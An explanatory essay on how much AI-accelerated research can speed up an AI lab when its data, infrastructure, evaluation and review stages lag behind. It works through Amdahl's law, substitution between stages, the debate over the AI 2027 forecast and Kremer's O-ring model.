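# How far faster research speeds up an AI lab when data, infrastructure, evaluation and review do not keep pace

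## The stages of work in an AI lab

An AI lab is an organisation that develops large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Labs have begun to use their own models to build the next ones: AI systems write much of the code, run experiments and sometimes propose what to try. Many forecasts of very fast AI progress start from this fact and predict that better models will do better research, which will produce still better models in ever shorter cycles. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines in *When AI builds itself* (2026) as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic adds that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

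Research is only part of the work in an AI lab. People also gather and clean training text, keep thousands of processors running, test the resulting models and decide whether they are fit to release. These forecasts assume that faster thinking leads to faster model improvement, but if AI makes researchers ten times faster while everyone else works at the old pace, the lab as a whole will speed up by less than that. If the lab becomes nearly ten times faster, regulators and safety researchers may have months to react to changes that would once have taken years, but they will have much longer if it becomes barely twice as fast. The kind of work that holds the rest back is called the binding constraint, or bottleneck, and an extra person, dollar or processor helps most there.

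A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. A training run is the long computation that sets the parameters. Software feeds text to the model, compares each prediction with what followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Labs train models on a cluster, a large group of specialised processors (GPUs) with fast links between them. An experiment is usually a small training run, or a test of an existing model, that answers a question and produces nothing for users. The computing power used for experiments is called experimental compute. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor and access to the cluster.

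Anthropic sorts the work into two categories, engineering and research. A finer division into five stages is more useful for studying speed, because engineering includes jobs that move at very different rates. The stages are research (thinking of changes and testing them at small scale), data (collecting and preparing what the model trains on), infrastructure (running the cluster and the large training runs), evaluation (measuring what the model can do and what it might do wrong) and review (deciding whether to release code and, eventually, the model).

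### One improvement, from idea to release

Suppose a researcher thinks her lab's filter for web pages throws away too much good writing. She proposes a new filter, a small program that scores every page for usefulness and discards those below a cut-off.

She starts with research. She, or an AI agent working for her, writes the filter and runs it on a sample of pages. Then she trains two small models that differ only in the filter that chose their text, and compares their scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. This takes her own time and some experimental compute. Results from small models are hard to interpret, though. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the Allen Institute for AI and its partner universities built a family of open models. The team wanted to base its decisions on small models, but such models may score no better than chance on some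 tasks, and the differences between them are hard to tell from noise. So the team had to build its own test suite, which pools related tasks, uses substitute measures that work at small scale, and adds examples to the noisiest tasks or drops them.

Researchers can also test a change on a model that is already partway through training, though this takes more compute. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes such a test, in which the change was new legal texts rather than a filter. NVIDIA took a checkpoint (a saved copy) of a 30-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It trained the model on another 100 billion tokens and tested it on more than 100 legal tasks. The legal texts raised the average score from 64.6 to 74.7, and NVIDIA then added them to the 20-trillion-token run of a 550-billion-parameter model. The research stage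 thus produces a recipe and some evidence that it works, but not yet a better product.

Data engineers take over the recipe. They run the filter over the whole collection of web pages, remove duplicates, strip out text that contains benchmark questions, and decide how much web text to mix with code, mathematics and scientific papers. This work depends partly on computation and partly on outside sources such as websites, public archives, firms that sell data, people who write or label examples, and other companies' models. For the legal texts, NVIDIA's staff used a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write 5.4 million summaries of court cases.

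Other researchers at the lab also have competing proposals for the same training run, and two changes that each help alone may not help together. For the middle phase of training, Ettinger and colleagues first ran quick, separate tests of individual data sources, then tested whole candidate mixes centrally. A filter that passed its own trial could still be dropped at the second step. This process produces a finished dataset for the large run.

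The infrastructure stage begins when that run needs a slot on the cluster. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes training runs that shared a cluster with other work. Rules set each job's priority and determined which jobs could interrupt others. Once a run has started, engineers have to keep it running. The K2 Team treated hardware faults as routine. Its software saved a checkpoint about every 250 training steps and restarted from the latest one after a failure. A separate monitor checked every half hour whether the model's prediction error had jumped.

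The large training run takes weeks. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, Ettinger and colleagues counted about 47 days of base training, most of it on 1,024 GPUs, and another nine days of post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to reason at length and follow instructions. A filter for web text changes only the base training, but the lab has to repeat every later phase on the new model. The 56-day total excludes the time spent developing the recipe, because the team was largely applying a method it had already settled on. Published timelines can also omit the gaps between phases, as the K2 Team's chart of training time does. During those gaps, the team prepared data, ran further experiments or queued for the cluster.

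Evaluation starts long before the training run ends. Staff test intermediate checkpoints to catch problems early and report their findings to the data and training teams. At the end of base training, NVIDIA had many candidate models, each an average of several checkpoints, and picked one that balanced knowledge, mathematics and code. Evaluation requires people who can design tests, computing power to run them, and people or software to grade the answers. To test safety, the K2 Team scored more than 16,000 answers from each model, using another AI model as the grader, and tested its largest model as an agent on 311 tasks. People graded the agent tasks in which a user pushes the model towards harm over several rounds. Other staff then have to act on the results.

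Review happens at two points. Before the filter's code joins the lab's shared codebase, a second engineer or, increasingly, an AI reviewer checks it for mistakes. This work grows with the number of changes, and Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck there. The second review comes just before release, when safety staff, lawyers and managers look at the test results and decide on what terms the model can be released. The K2 Team judged several of its models fit for use as chatbots, given further safeguards. For use as agents it set conditions, including a human in the loop for consequential actions. If the reviewers ask for changes, the model goes back to training or evaluation, and the researcher waits a little longer to find out how much her filter helped users.

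### Who does the work

The stages would matter less if the same people did everything, since a researcher with spare time could help with the data. Contributor lists in technical reports give a rough check on whether this is the case. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the white paper for the model family that includes Nemotron 3 Ultra, lists people under headings that match the five stages fairly well. The K2 Team's headings match them less closely.

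| Stage | Headings in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | Headings in *K2-Horizon* |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Architecture; Pretraining; Posttraining | Pre-Training and Post-Training "ML & Infrastructure" |
| Data | Pretraining Data | Pre-, Mid- and Post-training Data |
| Infrastructure | Infrastructure; Pretraining and Posttraining Software | The same "ML & Infrastructure" groups |
| Evaluation | Evaluation, Safety and Release | Evaluation |
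| Review | Legal and Compliance; Evaluation, Safety and Release | No heading of its own |

At NVIDIA the separation is partial. None of the 24 people listed under "Infrastructure" is also listed under "Pretraining Data", and the lawyers and compliance staff are not listed among the architects. But one contributor is listed under six headings, from data to post-training software. Specialists who run clusters or clear legal questions seem hard to replace with other staff, while researchers, data engineers and software engineers overlap a good deal.

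Other developers group the work differently. Liu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, put research and engineering in one group and list data annotators and business and compliance staff outside it. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), on another NVIDIA model, has one list for safety and another for evaluation, product and legal work together. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), on a smaller project, credits the same four people with tuning the cluster, scaling up the training software and "emergency debugging", and seven others with acquiring the base model's data.

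All of these developers publish their models' parameters, and the biggest closed labs may organise themselves differently. Contributor lists also omit hours, so they don't show which stage takes the most work. The data stage is especially hard for outsiders to see. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines what developers disclose about base training in 41 model releases. Of the 27 releases that included the parameters but not everything needed to reproduce the model, 23 gave the size of the training data and only five explained how the developer had acquired it.

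### Three measures of speed

Claims that AI speeds up AI research often conflate quantities that can differ enormously. The narrowest is the task speed-up, or how many times faster one task gets done with AI than without it. If an agent writes the web filter in an hour and the researcher would have needed a week, the task speed-up is large. In a related test, Anthropic regularly gives a new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version. By April 2026, the best result ran about 52 times faster than the starting code. Strictly, that number measures how fast the code runs, not how long it took to write, and Anthropic warns that it "should not be read as a real-world training speedup".

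Researcher uplift is how many times more a researcher produces with AI than without it, across the whole job. The job includes reading results, arguing with colleagues, choosing what to try next and waiting for experiments to finish, and AI may help less with these than with other parts. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and their median estimate of their own uplift was about four. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

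The lab speed-up is how many times faster the whole lab improves its models, and it is the number to use in forecasting self-improvement. It is normally smaller than researcher uplift because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Finishing a filter a week early does not speed up the lab if the next large training run still starts on the same day.

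Getting ideas sooner can still help a lab with a fixed schedule. A researcher who used to produce one filter might now produce five in the same time and send only the best to the large run. Each new model would then improve by more, even if the lab released models no more often. Release dates alone are therefore not enough to measure how much a lab has sped up.

### Why a stage stays slow

Some delays occur because AI cannot yet do the work. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse than they are at choosing goals. A person still has to decide whether web filters are worth a month of attention, or notice that a benchmark no longer measures anything useful. These delays should shrink as models improve, although nobody knows how quickly.

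Other work waits on a physical process. The GPUs in a training run perform a certain number of operations a second, and using a more capable agent to monitor the run does not raise that number. Researchers can shorten the wait by finding a training method that needs fewer operations, and a lab can shorten it by buying more GPUs. But adding GPUs depends on chip factories, power lines and construction crews, and Anthropic names chip fabrication and grid expansion among the things that might set the pace of AI progress.

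People may also keep a task in human hands on purpose. The K2 Team's monitor could restart a troubled run by itself, and in one stretch the run resumed more than forty times from the same checkpoint without permanently getting past the problem. The team had deliberately built no guard against such repetition, because it wanted repeated failures to bring in an engineer, who would decide how far back to go. People often keep release decisions for themselves too. An AI system could draft the safety assessment and perhaps even make a sensible recommendation, but a lab might still require a named person to sign it. Better models do not remove this kind of delay. It lasts until someone decides to drop the human step, which becomes more tempting as the rest of the lab gets faster.

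## Speed limits: Amdahl's law and substitution between stages

How much a slow stage holds back a lab depends on how much of the lab's time the stage takes and whether the lab can do less of that work. Computer engineers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when many hoped to build faster machines by connecting large numbers of processors. Amdahl (1967) objected that programs include bookkeeping that a machine has to do one step at a time. This "housekeeping" made up about 40% of the instructions in ordinary use, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might cut that share by half, but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that the bookkeeping alone would limit parallel machines to five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

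His paper has no equations, but the reasoning fits in a line. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share p of that time goes to work that becomes s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part takes p/s, so the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

This is Amdahl's law. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). If housekeeping takes 20% of the time, the limit is 5, the lower end of Amdahl's range.

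### An invented lab

Our example is an invented lab with 100 staff, of whom 40 work on research and 15 on each of data, infrastructure, evaluation and review. Labs rarely publish such figures, so we chose round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A typical project spends 40 days in research and then 15 days in each of the other stages, for a total of 100 days.

If AI agents make research ten times faster, the 40 days of research become 4 and the project takes 64 days instead of 100, a speed-up of 1.56 times. If research took no time at all, the project would still take 60 days, only four fewer, and the speed-up would be 1.67 times. Amdahl made the same point about computers, arguing that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

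The picture changes as AI speeds up more of the stages.

| Stages that AI speeds up | Share of time | Each ten times faster | Each infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| Research, data | 55% | 1.98 | 2.22 |
| Research, data, infrastructure | 70% | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| All except review | 85% | 4.26 | 6.67 |
| All five | 100% | 10 | No limit |

Most of the gain comes from speeding up the last slow stage. Speeding up data as well as research takes the lab from 1.56 to 1.98 times its original speed, while speeding up review after every other stage takes it from 4.26 to 10 times. So a lab could automate most of its work, see only a modest acceleration, and then speed up sharply when it automates the last human stage. A small gain today is weak evidence that later gains will be small too.

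The shares in the formula have to be shares of the time that determines the finish date. Staff time is a poor guide to this when a project has to wait for machines. Base training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took about 47 days, and a run of that length can hold up a project while only a few engineers watch over it. If the invented lab's project also had to wait 47 days for a training run, it would take 147 days, and infinitely fast research would cut that to 107. The speed-up would then be 1.37 instead of 1.67, even though the same people would be doing the same work.

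### One project or many

Amdahl's law describes how long one job of fixed size takes. A lab has many projects under way at once, and it may care more about its throughput, the number it finishes in a month. Suppose the invented lab finishes ten projects a month, with three people on each project at any time. After AI speeds up research, the researchers could hand over a hundred projects a month, but the 15 people in the data stage can still handle only ten. If the lab starts no more than ten a month, each project takes 64 days instead of 100, but the lab still finishes ten a month. If it starts more, the extra projects pile up waiting for the data stage.

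To finish more projects, the lab has to move people. About 6 researchers with AI can do the work of 62 without it, which leaves 94 staff for the other four stages, or 23 to 24 in each. Every stage can then handle about 15.6 projects a month. Throughput rises by a factor of 1.56, the same factor by which delay falls under Amdahl's law. The two figures match only if the researchers who move are as good at data work or review as the people already there.

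Adding capacity can also raise throughput without shortening any delay. With a second cluster, a lab can train two models at once, but neither finishes sooner. If self-improvement requires each model to be finished before it can help build the next, the length of one cycle limits how many generations the lab can complete in a year, however many projects it runs in parallel.

A third possibility is to keep the number of projects the same and do more research on each. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) makes the corresponding point about computers, that more processors can be used to run larger problems. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Work that could not be split among the processors took 0.4 to 0.8% of the time. For shares like these, Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of about 110 to 200, but the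 group reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

The two results do not conflict, because Gustafson asked a different question. People with a bigger machine usually use a finer grid or more time steps and let the program run for as long as before, rather than running the old problem faster. Loading the program takes no longer when the grid is finer, so the part that cannot be split becomes a smaller share of the total work. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and asked how long a single processor would have needed for the enlarged problem. If the parallel part takes a share p′ of the time on the new machine and N processors share it, a single processor would take (1 − p′) + N × p′ times as long.

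For the invented lab, this formula gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. The researchers still spend 40 days on each project but do ten times as much research in that time. The old lab would have needed 460 days to do the same work. The formula measures the amount of work, though, and ten times as much research will probably not make a project's result ten times as good. Suppose the researchers use the extra capacity to try ten ideas instead of one and pass on the best. If the value of ideas followed a bell curve whose standard deviation equalled its mean, the idea they passed on would be worth about 2.5 average ideas, and only if small trials always identified the best one.

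### How well one stage can replace another

These answers differ because they make different assumptions about how far more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES function. For a lab with several stages, it has the form

output = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Each x is the amount of work a stage gets done, set to 1 before AI arrives, and each w is the stage's weight, taken to be its share of staff. The weights sum to 1, so output also starts at 1. σ is the elasticity of substitution. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, an organisation that minimises its costs will raise the ratio of the first to the second by about σ%. When σ is 0, it always uses the inputs in fixed proportions, like wheels and frames on a bicycle. When σ is below 1, the inputs are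 complements, meaning each loses value when the other is scarce. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes.

In the invented lab, research becomes ten times faster and no staff move between stages, so x is 10 for research and 1 for everything else. As σ approaches zero, output stays at 1. At σ = 0.5 it is 1.56, because r is then −1 and the CES function becomes Amdahl's formula. At σ = 1 it is 10^0.4, or 2.5, and when the stages are perfect substitutes it is 4.6, Gustafson's figure. Making research ten times faster therefore multiplies output by between 1 and 4.6, depending on σ, which an organisation chart does not show.

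The same function gives the limit when part of the work stays at human speed and the rest becomes infinitely fast. Let h be the share that stays slow. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so an infinite x raised to the power r is zero and the fast stages drop out of the sum. What remains is

output = (h × x^r)^(1/r) = x / h^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where x is the work done in each slow stage. If staff cannot change stage, x is still 1. The limit is then 1 for fixed proportions and 1/h at σ = 0.5. If everyone moves into the slow stages, the whole staff spreads over a share h of the work, and x rises to 1/h. Moving staff thus multiplies the limit by 1/h whatever the value of σ, and the general formula becomes 1/h^(1/(1 − σ)). For fixed proportions this is 1/h, and at σ = 0.5 it is 1/h².

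| How stages combine | Can staff change stage? | Limit | Only research fast (h = 0.6) | All except review fast (h = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Yes | 1/h | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| σ = 0.5 | No | 1/h | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| σ = 0.5 | Yes | 1/h² | 2.8 | 44 |

Two different sets of assumptions give Amdahl's limit. In the first, stages cannot replace each other but people can move between them. In the second, people cannot move, but plentiful research makes up for some of the missing review. When only research is fast, the choice of assumptions matters fairly little, since every limit lies between 1 and 2.8. When review is the only slow stage, the same assumptions give limits from 1 to 44.

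The limit of 44 is doubtful because it requires all 85 people from the other stages to become good reviewers. Judging by NVIDIA's contributor lists, engineers work across several stages, but lawyers and cluster specialists do not. If only half of the 85 could review, the limit would fall to about 26.

It is also unclear whether extra research can replace review. A lab cannot make up for a missing safety assessment with a better web filter, which suggests an elasticity of substitution (σ) near zero. But it can put ten improvements into one release and assess that release once, which reduces the review needed per improvement. Bundling saves less review when checking code, because someone has to read every change.

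Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the same formula from a model of AI research as a continuous range of tasks. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. The model assigns people and computing power to tasks to maximise research output. By Lemma 1, L researchers can never produce more than L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), however much AI labour they have. With h = 1 − α, this is the limit for staff who can move, because the model always assigns people where they help most.

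The lemma contains a second limit: output cannot exceed the sum of human and AI labour. AI labour is finite because it runs on inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models. Suppose the invented lab has AI labour equal to 900 people, AI can do everything except review, and σ is 0.5. Tadepalli's formula then gives an output 9.7 times that of the staff alone, far below the limit of 44 set by human review. Getting even halfway to 44 would take AI labour equal to about 3,200 people. If AI could do only the research, AI labour equal to 900 people would bring the lab to 2.6 times its old output, close to the limit of 2.8. In this example, human-only work is the main limit on output early on, and the supply of AI labour becomes the main limit as more of the work is automated.

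Tadepalli's tasks all belong to research, so applying the lemma to a whole lab goes beyond its original use. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli names as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The result is very sensitive to σ. The limit rises from 44 to about 130 when σ is 0.61, the baseline that Tadepalli borrows from another economic model.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

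The best-known argument about Amdahl's law and AI labs concerns *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It estimates how long people would take to reach a series of milestones without AI help, then divides those times by the assumed speedup from AI. That speedup is 5x with a "superhuman coder", 25x with a "superhuman AI researcher", 250x with a "superintelligent AI researcher" and 2,000x with a system far better than people at every cognitive task. Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) adds up the median estimates and finds that the forecast fits well over a century of human work into a few years.

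He objects that speed-ups of this size leave no room for exceptions, and some of the many activities in developing a model will be harder to automate than others. In reply to a comment, he gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but hardly better than people at the other ten, those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so the whole can go at most 100 times faster.

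Taken literally, the example rules out the forecast speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 but not those of 5 and 25. However, the 1% is a minimum. If all 200 activities were the same size, the ten slow ones would make up 5% of the work and the limit would be 20, which would also rule out 25. For a speed-up of 5, at most a fifth of the work can stay at human speed, or one day in a five-day week. That maximum falls to about an hour and a half a week for a speed-up of 25, about ten minutes for 250, and little more than one minute for 2,000.

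*AI 2027* had anticipated part of this with the example of an AI that chooses experiments superbly but does nothing to speed up carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 2, but much better choices of experiment could still more than double the pace of progress. The point is sound, because Amdahl's formula counts finished jobs and ignores how much each is worth. If every project that reached the invented lab's data stage were based on an idea worth four times as much, the lab would improve its models four times as fast, even if data, infrastructure, evaluation and review kept their old pace.

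Newman replied that this treats progress as a product of two factors, whereas a lab does many different things and better experiments do not make up for shortfalls in all of them. He also expected AI to be able to run experiments well before it had good judgement about them. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, doubted that the gap would be long and pointed to early signs that AI could take over some of this judgement. Anthropic describes Claude as better at running experiments than at choosing goals, which suggests that there is a gap but does not show how long it will last.

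Other commenters argued that a lab would do less of the slow work. One gave the example of engineers, who took less than a thousand years to build aircraft far heavier than the largest bird because they ignored methods that, like evolution, took a million years. The commenter suggested that AI researchers might likewise avoid methods that need months of experiments and learn what they can from very small models. Newman answered that finding algorithms quickly is valuable but is only part of the work, and that a lab may learn nothing about some important abilities from small models. In the CES function, this is a disagreement about σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another.

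Another reply was that if experiments are limited by computing power, a better researcher can learn more from each one. A commenter guessed that an AI with much better judgement, and no mistakes in carrying out its plans, could make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. The guess was based on an impression that the median employee at an AI company gets perhaps a tenth as much from computing power as the best one, and it extended that gap well beyond the human range. The commenter offered no measurements for either step, so the figure is more an assumption the forecast depends on than an estimate of what is likely.

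Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed Newman's mind by disputing a definition. Newman had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean a system that does what people with that job title do. Greenblatt argued that the milestones refer to the AI's weakest relevant ability, so an AI that still left people with an essential slow task would not yet qualify. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted this reading and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He added that milestones defined so broadly might take longer to reach. The slow stages would then delay the superhuman researcher's arrival instead of limiting what it can do.

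Amdahl himself allowed that slow steps could become fast in turn. He wrote that it is always hard to foresee how engineers will get round a bottleneck, since otherwise they would have done so already, but that they had overcome each earlier one. In a numerical version from the same thread, if AI systems are only as good as people at Newman's ten slow activities but work 30 times faster, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. Newman objected that speed does not help where the output is too poor to use, because if many fast systems choose bad experiments, people still have to do the choosing. Another commenter pointed out that people have to lay cables and replace failed processors by hand, and faster thinking does not speed up that work.

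Even the broad definition leaves out some of the five stages. In a comment that Newman quotes, Lifland wrote that the forecast's factor covers everything researchers and engineers currently do to improve AI's own research ability, but that data collection should probably be treated separately. Another commenter proposed also excluding safety evaluation and legal work if the question is how fast a lab can improve its models internally. In the invented lab, excluding data, evaluation and review would leave 40 researchers and 15 infrastructure staff. Infinitely fast research would then speed up the lab 3.7 times (55/15) instead of 1.67 times. People who disagree about the effect of faster research may be counting different stages. If a lab uses new models internally long before releasing them, its speedup could be large when only internal improvement counts but small when all the stages before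 release count.

### Slow corporations

Another argument does not depend on listing the stages. A commenter on Newman's follow-up asked him to imagine an AI company with 300 mediocre researchers who think and write code 100 times more slowly than real ones. The commenter argued that this company would surely fall far behind OpenAI even with the same computing power, and suggested that if slowing researchers down does so much harm, speeding them up should help by a comparable amount. Newman found this helpful but was still unsure about work other than thinking, coding and analysing data.

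*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) develops the idea with three imaginary companies that have the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an H100, an NVIDIA GPU.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading lab | A leading lab after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
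| H100 processors | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical lab with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times faster than a person. The essay's rough estimate is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in at most about a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp involves the same 50-fold change in speed as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and a larger change in headcount. It should therefore bring at least a similar gain, and the essay's best guess is about 20-fold. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be far less productive than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to gain little, needs a reason why the two steps differ.

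Amdahl's formula offers an explanation. Suppose that labour accounts for half of what determines a lab's progress and computing power for the other half. Making labour 50 times slower gives 1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 50), so the lab becomes about 25 times slower. Making labour 50 times faster gives 1/(0.5 + 0.5/50), a gain of just under 2. When inputs are complements, losing most of one slows progress severely, while gaining much more of it helps only a little. Even infinitely fast labour could bring a 20-fold gain only if computing power accounted for no more than 5%. At σ = 1, by contrast, the loss and the gain are both about 7-fold, so the argument's symmetry comes from an assumption about σ.

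The essay uses a wheat farm to illustrate the problem. With a hundredth of its water, the farm loses most of its crop, but a hundred times the water hardly increases it. One of the essay's two answers is a story about aliens who work 50 times more slowly than people and have equally mediocre researchers. They could ask the same question about speeding up, and doing so would help them enormously, taking them roughly to where human labs are now. Unless people have reason to think they are at the point where the gains run out, they should expect much the same. This is a fair reply to someone who knows nothing about how labs work. But a lab can find out whether its researchers spend their time waiting for processors, and if they do, it has reason to expect less.

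The other answer is that the computing power available for research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, and 2025. If labour and computing power worked well together only within a narrow range of proportions, that growth should have pushed the field far outside that range, and extra processors should have stopped helping long ago.

A commenter objected that this counts the wrong input. Researchers may need experiments not much smaller than the largest training runs of the day, and the number of these may not have grown at all. If a lab's experimental compute and its largest run both become ten times bigger, a trial at 1% of full scale also takes ten times as much compute, so the lab can run only as many as before. On this view, the past decade doesn't show what happens when the ratio of researchers to useful experiments changes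 a great deal. The choice of input also affects estimates of σ, and Tadepalli cites some that are above 1 and some below, depending on which measure of computing power is used.

The reply was that researchers should still learn something from experiments at smaller scales, and that a lab with very fast researchers could aim for smaller models. It might plan for a training run of about 10^25 operations, perhaps 1,000 times smaller than it would otherwise choose. A little over four years of better algorithms would roughly make up the difference. The objector agreed that this could work but doubted that it always would. Labs could hardly have developed tool use or step-by-step reasoning by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, because models that small are too weak for the experiments to show anything. Ettinger and colleagues had a milder version of this problem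 when some of their small models scored no better than chance.

Both sides may be right about different kinds of research. The benefit of a better data filter or a faster training method often shows up in small models, so a lab with a hundred times as many good ideas could test many of them with little compute. But when an ability appears only in large models, even a very fast research team has to wait for a large run.

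## Quality limits: the O-ring model

Mistakes are also most expensive in a large training run. Amdahl's law includes only the time each stage takes, so applying it assumes that the results are good enough to use. If the dataset is full of errors, the lab gets a poor model however quickly its researchers had their ideas.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic model around mistakes like this. He named it after the seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In the model, a product goes through n tasks. Each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's full value that survives the task on average. A quality of 0.95 could describe a worker who always leaves a flaw that takes 5% off the value, or one who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins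 the product the other 5%. Mistakes in different tasks are independent. For a given amount of equipment, expected output is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Extra workers on a single product cannot make up for poor ones, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

Suppose each of an AI lab's five stages has a quality of 0.95. The product is 0.95⁵, so the average model reaches 77% of its potential value. If AI makes research perfect, this rises only to 81%. If the quality of data work falls to 0.5 instead, the model reaches only 41% of its potential value, and perfect research would raise that only to 43%. Bad data work therefore nearly halves the benefit of better research. Kremer gives a similar example in which quality halves in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%, and so does the benefit of doing any other task better.

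The choice of five stages is arbitrary, but it matters less than it seems. Kremer notes that a waiter's job can count as one task at a quality of 0.97 or three at about 0.99 each, because dividing up a job does not create new mistakes. A more complicated recipe does, because it adds steps that can go wrong. With 20 such steps, each at 0.95, the product is only 0.36.

### Capped quality and weak links

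In Kremer's formula, a 1% improvement in the quality of any stage raises output by 1%, however bad the other stages are, which means the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1. If the quality of research could rise tenfold, output would rise tenfold too. But quality is capped at 1, so improving a stage that is already at 0.95 can raise output by only about 5%. The cap makes sense for a dataset or a safety test, which cannot be more than fully correct, but less sense for ideas, because a brilliant idea may be worth many times as much as a sound one.

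The model in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* (Jones, 2008) has no such cap, but its inputs are harder to replace. Jones's example is a sock factory, where good instructions are of little use without yarn, machines, electricity and an export licence. He treats output as an average that gives extra weight to the worst inputs, so σ is below 1. At σ = 1 the average is the geometric mean, at 0.5 it is the harmonic mean, and as σ approaches zero it becomes the smallest input. As in the invented lab, output has a limit whenever σ is below 1, even if research improves endlessly.

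Jones describes Kremer's model as having fixed proportions, or σ = 0. That is right for the number of workers, because every task needs its own workers, but the workers' qualities multiply together.

The choice of σ can determine a forecast in advance. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model how AI research could lead to explosive growth, assuming σ = 1 between tasks within each sector. Autor (2026) notes in his lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that this assumption "eliminates bottlenecks by construction".

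*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, with σ well below 1, for research as well as production. In its model, either people or machines can do each task. Machines improve faster, so firms gradually give them more tasks. New ideas make both people and machines more productive, and machines can also take over the tasks involved in finding ideas. Automation therefore leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth accelerates, but slowly, because the tasks that people still do limit output even when machines do most tasks. Growth becomes explosive only when machines take over the last of these limiting tasks.

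Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticised an earlier version of this model for having a single stock of ideas that raises productivity on every task. In practice, a task that held everything back would attract research aimed at it. The model also has no separate category for ideas about AI, so it cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI. Coey doubted that relationships estimated from the past 40 years would hold once AI helps scientists combine earlier findings and decide where to look.

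The point about aiming research is stronger for a lab than for an economy, because a lab whose reviewers cannot keep up can assign researchers to build better review tools the following week. But those tools would do little to speed up a signature that the lab has decided only a person may give.

### Freed time and bundled automation

Kremer treats quality as a fixed trait of the worker, but people often do a task better when they have more time for it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds this effect to the model. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the rest. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take more care over strategy.

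In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas considers the case where quality is proportional to time. A worker with five tasks gives each a fifth of the day. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can give each of the other four a quarter of the day, 1.25 times as long as before. If the machine does its task as well as the worker did, output rises by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. Output still rises if the machine does the task worse, as long as it reaches 41% of the worker's old quality.

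A gain this large requires quality to keep rising as people spend more time on each task. If all five tasks started at 0.95 and quality could not exceed 1, extra time could at best make the other four perfect. Output would then rise from 0.77 to 0.95, a factor of 1.23. The focus mechanism therefore matters most where people do poor work because they are rushed.

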